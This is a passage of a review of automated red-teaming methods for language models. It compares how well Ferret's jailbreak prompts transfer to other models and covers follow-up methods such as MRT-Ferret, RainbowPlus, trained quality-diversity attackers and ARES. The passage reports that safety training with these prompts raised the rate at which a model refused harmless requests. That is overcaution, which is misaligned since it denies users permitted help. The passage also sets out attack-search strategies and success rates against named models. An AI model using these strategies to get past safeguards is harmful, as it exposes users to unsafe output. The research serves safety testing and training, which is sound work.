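The filter again provides most of the improvement, and Ferret adds between one and seven points. Any one of these gaps could be noise, but Ferret leads the filtered baseline on all five targets, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. Ferret also saves time on all three new targets, from 18% against Mistral to 44% against the 13B model. Without GPT-4's verdicts, however, we can't tell whether these gains extend beyond the classifier that the search itself uses.

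Ferret's results are most encouraging on the larger Llama model, where its gains in both success and time were biggest. The Mistral 7B results are less informative because both methods nearly filled the archive within an hour. Mistral 7B also served as Ferret's mutator, so the same model was both attacker and target in that experiment.

Peak success was between 84% and 90% with smaller reward models, compared with 95% with the full-size one, which suggests that the quality of the scorer matters a great deal. Pala and colleagues do not name the target, but the 95% matches their result for Llama 2-chat 7B, where the filtered baseline reached 89% with one candidate per visit. If that was the target, writing five candidates raised peak success little, if at all, when a weaker model chose among them.

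The test of one to five mutations does not show which number is most efficient, because it measured progress per iteration, and an iteration with five mutations takes more work than one with a single mutation. Plotting the same curves against minutes or target queries would show this.

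## Do Ferret's prompts and ideas carry over to other models and later research?

Ferret's prompts work on other models, but much less often than on their original target. On those models, they work only about as well as prompts from Rainbow Teaming with the category filter. Later researchers have adapted the method to whole conversations and used its prompts to train a safer model.

### Trying the prompts on other models

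Searching for prompts against a large model takes a lot of compute. If prompts found against a small model also work on a large one, a tester can run the search on the small model and reuse the results.

To test whether the prompts carry over to other models, Pala and colleagues took the best archive each method had produced against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. They tried its prompts on other Llama models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Llama Guard 2 as the only judge. They report average success rates of 35% for Rainbow Teaming, 47% for Rainbow Teaming with the filter and 51% for Ferret.

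However, these averages include each archive's score on its own target, which doesn't measure transfer. Without those scores, the averages fall to 31%, 39% and 43%, but Ferret's lead over the filtered baseline stays at about four points. The table gives the success rates on the other models.

| Method | Original target | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | Average |
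|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2 7B | – | 30% | 25% | 26% | 34% | 25% | 28% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 3 8B | 25% | 26% | 28% | – | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| With filter | Llama 2 7B | – | 32% | 36% | 45% | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| With filter | Llama 3 8B | 19% | 11% | 18% | – | 67% | 45% | 32% |
| Ferret | Llama 2 7B | – | 35% | 29% | 35% | 55% | 49% | 41% |
| Ferret | Llama 3 8B | 44% | 30% | 29% | – | 69% | 51% | 45% |

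Ferret's prompts transfer better than the filtered baseline's from Llama 3, but worse from Llama 2. Ferret's overall lead comes entirely from trying the Llama 3 archives on the three Llama 2 models, where Ferret averages 34% and the filtered baseline 16%. Across the other seven scores, the filtered baseline is slightly ahead, 48% to 46%. Its 16% average is lower than even the plain baseline's 26% on the same models. Each method was run only once per target, so that low average could come from one unlucky archive.

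The two methods also score similarly on the models a tester would most want to reach this way. Averaged over both archives, the filtered baseline scores 63.5% on Llama 3 70B and Ferret scores 62%. On GPT-4o, the baseline scores 48.5% and Ferret scores 50%. With 110 prompts in an archive, a gap of 1.5 points is fewer than two prompts, so these results show no clear benefit from writing five candidates and ranking them with a reward model.

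The filter seems to help more, since the plain baseline reaches only 44.5% on Llama 3 70B and 32.5% on GPT-4o. But Llama Guard 2 is again both filter and judge, which favors the filtered methods. Pala and colleagues did not report GPT-4 verdicts for the transfer tests, so the plain baseline may have drawn more harmful answers than its scores indicate, as it did on the original targets.

Pala and colleagues conclude that Ferret's prompts transfer to larger models, but the results depend heavily on the model. Ferret's archives average 62% on Llama 3 70B and 29% on the equally large Llama 2 70B. The Llama 2 archive worked better on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o than on the larger Llama 2 models, so belonging to the same family as the original target doesn't guarantee success either.

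Reusing Ferret's prompts on a new model is also a poor substitute for searching that model directly, when a direct search is practical. Ferret's archive for Llama 2 7B succeeds 35% of the time against Llama 2 13B, but a direct search against the 13B model reached 94%. The archive could still serve as a quick first check. It might also be a better starting point for a new search than random prompts, but Pala and colleagues did not test this. They also did not try the original, unaltered prompts on the new models, so it is unclear how much of the archive's success there comes from the search.

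### MRT-Ferret

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina et al., 2025) adapted Ferret to conversations. The team, from NOVA University of Lisbon, was competing in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where it attacked AI coding assistants. Its version, MRT-Ferret (for multi-turn red teaming), has a 100-cell grid that pairs ten kinds of malicious software or cyberattack with Ferret's ten attack styles.

Each cell holds five messages, which the program sends to the target in order. The mutator rewrites the set to fit the cell's category and then its style, and a scoring model rates the resulting conversation from 0 to 1. The new set replaces the old one if it scores higher and isn't too similar to sets already in the archive. This check guards against near-copies better than Ferret's, which compares a candidate only with its parent. However, the messages are fixed in advance, so they don't adapt to the target's replies.

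MRT-Ferret leaves out the category filter and scores with safety classifiers instead of a reward model. According to Horal and colleagues, its mutator also keeps each set in its original cell, a restriction that made Rainbow Teaming less successful.

The team tried several combinations of models, then tested the resulting conversations on three targets. The last three columns show the success rates for four of these combinations.

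| Mutator | Model attacked during the search | Scorer | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard | 74% | 12% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Team's own judge | 78% | 33% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama Guard | 84% | 45% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Team's own judge | 89% | 51% | 86% |

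Replacing the mutator, Mistral 7B, with the much larger DeepSeek V3 raised success against Claude from 33% to 51% with the same scorer. Replacing the scorer, Llama Guard, with the team's own judge raised it from 45% to 51% with DeepSeek V3 as the mutator. Both changes also helped on the other two targets, and the mutator made the bigger difference each time. Ferret tries to make up for a small mutator with better scoring. These results show that better scoring helps, but they give little reason to think it can fully compensate.

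Some of the gain from the team's judge may not be real, because the same judge guided the search and helped grade the results. The judge was right on 79% of held-out examples of malicious code. But the search guided by Llama Guard reached 45% success against Claude and 76% against Nova Pro, so most of the success does not depend on this overlap.

Three of the four searches attacked Claude, and their conversations worked even better on Llama 3.1 and Nova Pro than on Claude. Conversations from the fourth search, which attacked Llama 3.1, rarely worked on Claude. This suggests that testers can find prompts that transfer better by searching against a model that is hard to attack, although the searches also differed in their mutators or scorers.

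Horal and colleagues used prompts from the best combination in the competition's third tournament. Another of their methods, RedTreez, chooses each message based on the target's previous answer. It reached 66% against Claude, well above MRT-Ferret's 51%, but only 74% against Nova Pro and 79% against Llama 3.1 with the same attacking model, DeepSeek V3. Adapting during the conversation may matter most when the target often refuses.

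### Other ways to find varied attacks

*RainbowPlus*, from April 2025, keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, so a cell can hold many prompts. After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, it had collected about 10,400 different prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, and their wording was about as varied. With one set of starting prompts, 87% of its stored prompts succeeded, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming.

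*RainbowPlus* cites Ferret but does not test it. It scores prompts in parallel, as Ferret does with its reward model. Each score is the probability of "unsafe" from a small version of Llama Guard 3. This resembles the simplest of Ferret's four scorers, which seemed to overfit to Llama Guard 2. *RainbowPlus* uses a larger Llama Guard 3 model for evaluation, so similar overfitting could be hard to detect.

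Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train models to write attacks instead of collecting a fixed list of prompts. A trained attacker can keep producing new prompts after the search ends. They start with four copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and give each a share of the attack styles to specialize in. The reward for a prompt, averaged over the target's possible answers, is:

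reward = P(intended category) × P(intended style) × P(unsafe)

If a prompt has a 90% probability of being in the right category and a 90% probability of drawing an unsafe answer, but only a 10% probability of being in the right style, its reward is about 0.08. This rewards the attacker for following the assigned style, and Ferret never checks whether prompts do this.

To measure variety, Wang and colleagues used classifiers to decide which of 154 cells each prompt belonged in. Their attackers filled 96% to 98% of the cells, depending on the target, while Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66% and Ruby Teaming 54% to 82%. Rainbow Teaming's low figures support the complaint that its prompts drift out of their assigned cells.

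However, a filled cell may not hold a successful attack. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the "unsafe" probabilities of the trained attackers' best prompts totaled 102 out of a possible 154, compared with 32 for Rainbow Teaming. The trained attackers also had a better start because they learned from prompts that PAIR had improved, while Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from the raw data. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with Ferret, whose category filter would probably have narrowed the gap.

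Two studies from 2026 change what the search works on. One of them, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026), keeps a grid but evolves combinations of named attack strategies instead of prompt text. The results are easier to interpret, but the experiment was small and measured success by checking for refusal phrases.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaces the grid with "species", groups of similar prompts that its program uses to choose parents for new prompts. A person has to choose a grid's categories in advance, so the grid may leave out weaknesses nobody thought of.

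They ran each version ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run, and no version was reliably best. The best prompts became less varied in meaning in every version, and having more species did not reliably prevent this. The results do show one advantage of Ferret's simpler fixed grid, which reserves a place for each category even when prompts in another category score higher. They don't show that grids are better, because no grid was tested under the same conditions.

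### ARES and the target's own reward model

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues criticize earlier red-teaming methods, including Ferret, for looking only at the target. They argue that such methods either treat the reward model as a perfect evaluator or repair it in isolation. This reward model is the one a developer uses to train the target, which is separate from the one that ranks Ferret's candidates.

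If a developer uses a prompt found by Ferret in further training, and the developer's reward model gives a high score to the harmful answer it draws, the training will reinforce that answer. Ferret cannot detect this problem because it does not test the developer's reward model. The criticism fairly describes what Ferret leaves out, but Pala and colleagues set out only to find prompts and did not propose a training method.

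ARES tests both the target model and the reward model. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt, then writes a safe answer and a harmful one. ARES checks whether the target responds unsafely and whether the reward model gives harmful answers high scores. The worst case is when both fail, because nothing in training would then correct the target. Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model on its mistakes, then use it to train the target.

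They also compared prompts from ARES with prompts from a rebuilt version of Ferret. They used 3,000 prompts from each method to train Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from 2025, without repairing its reward model. The table shows how often the trained models gave safe answers on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongReject, and how often they wrongly refused harmless requests. The first row shows the model with general helpfulness training but no added safety training.

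| Training data | Safe on HarmBench | Safe on StrongReject | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 75% | 79% | 7% |
| With Ferret's prompts | 82% | 90% | 13% |
| With ARES's prompts | 86% | 94% | 9% |

This is some of the evidence Pala and colleagues lacked when they suggested that Ferret's prompts could make models safer. The prompts appear to help, but the model also refuses harmless requests more often.

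In the rebuilt version, however, Qwen3 8B wrote the prompts and ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, filtered and scored them, so the test did not evaluate Ferret's reward model. Liang and colleagues also took 3,000 prompts from the final archive, while Ferret's original archive could hold only 110, one in each cell.

When Liang and colleagues also repaired the reward model, the target gave safe answers to 95% of HarmBench requests. This version used 4,000 prompts, but it had already reached 91% with 2,000. Without the repair, 3,000 ARES prompts gave 86%. The extra prompts therefore can't explain the whole improvement, which supports the argument that the reward model needs repair too.

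### Results on newer models

None of these papers reports the original Ferret's attack success rate against a model from 2025 or 2026. MRT-Ferret was tested only on models from 2024. Liang and colleagues measured how safe Qwen3 became after training, not how often Ferret's prompts had succeeded against it.

Related methods have had mixed results on newer models. *RainbowPlus* succeeded on 79% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2-chat 7B but only 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds up strategies before the test, reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano. Wang and colleagues found that prompts from their trained attackers transferred better than other methods' prompts to several larger models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. A high success rate on Llama 2 is therefore weak evidence about newer models, though this kind of search can still work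 on them.

FERRET, a similarly named method from Mehrabi and colleagues at Meta, offers no direct evidence about Ferret either. It generates an opening message, learns from earlier successes and failures, and extends the exchange to three turns of text and images. It succeeded in 21.7% of conversations with Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from 2025, 18.7% with GPT-4o and 15.3% with Claude 3 Haiku. GOAT, an earlier conversational attack method, reached 18.1%, 15.2% and 13.8% against the same models.

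These lower rates and Ferret's 95% measure different things. Mehrabi and colleagues counted all 3,900 conversations their method generated, including early failures, while Ferret's rate covers only the prompts left in the archive after a long selection process. The two methods also differ in their targets and in their use of images and multi-turn conversations.

Mehrabi and colleagues also had people label 1,000 of the conversations with Llama 4 Maverick. The labelers found violations in 27.4% of them, while Llama Guard flagged 21.7% of the full set. For single-turn attacks, the labelers found violations in only 6% of a sample of 250, while Llama Guard flagged 13.7% overall. Llama Guard seems to have undercounted violations in the conversations and overcounted them in the single-turn attacks.
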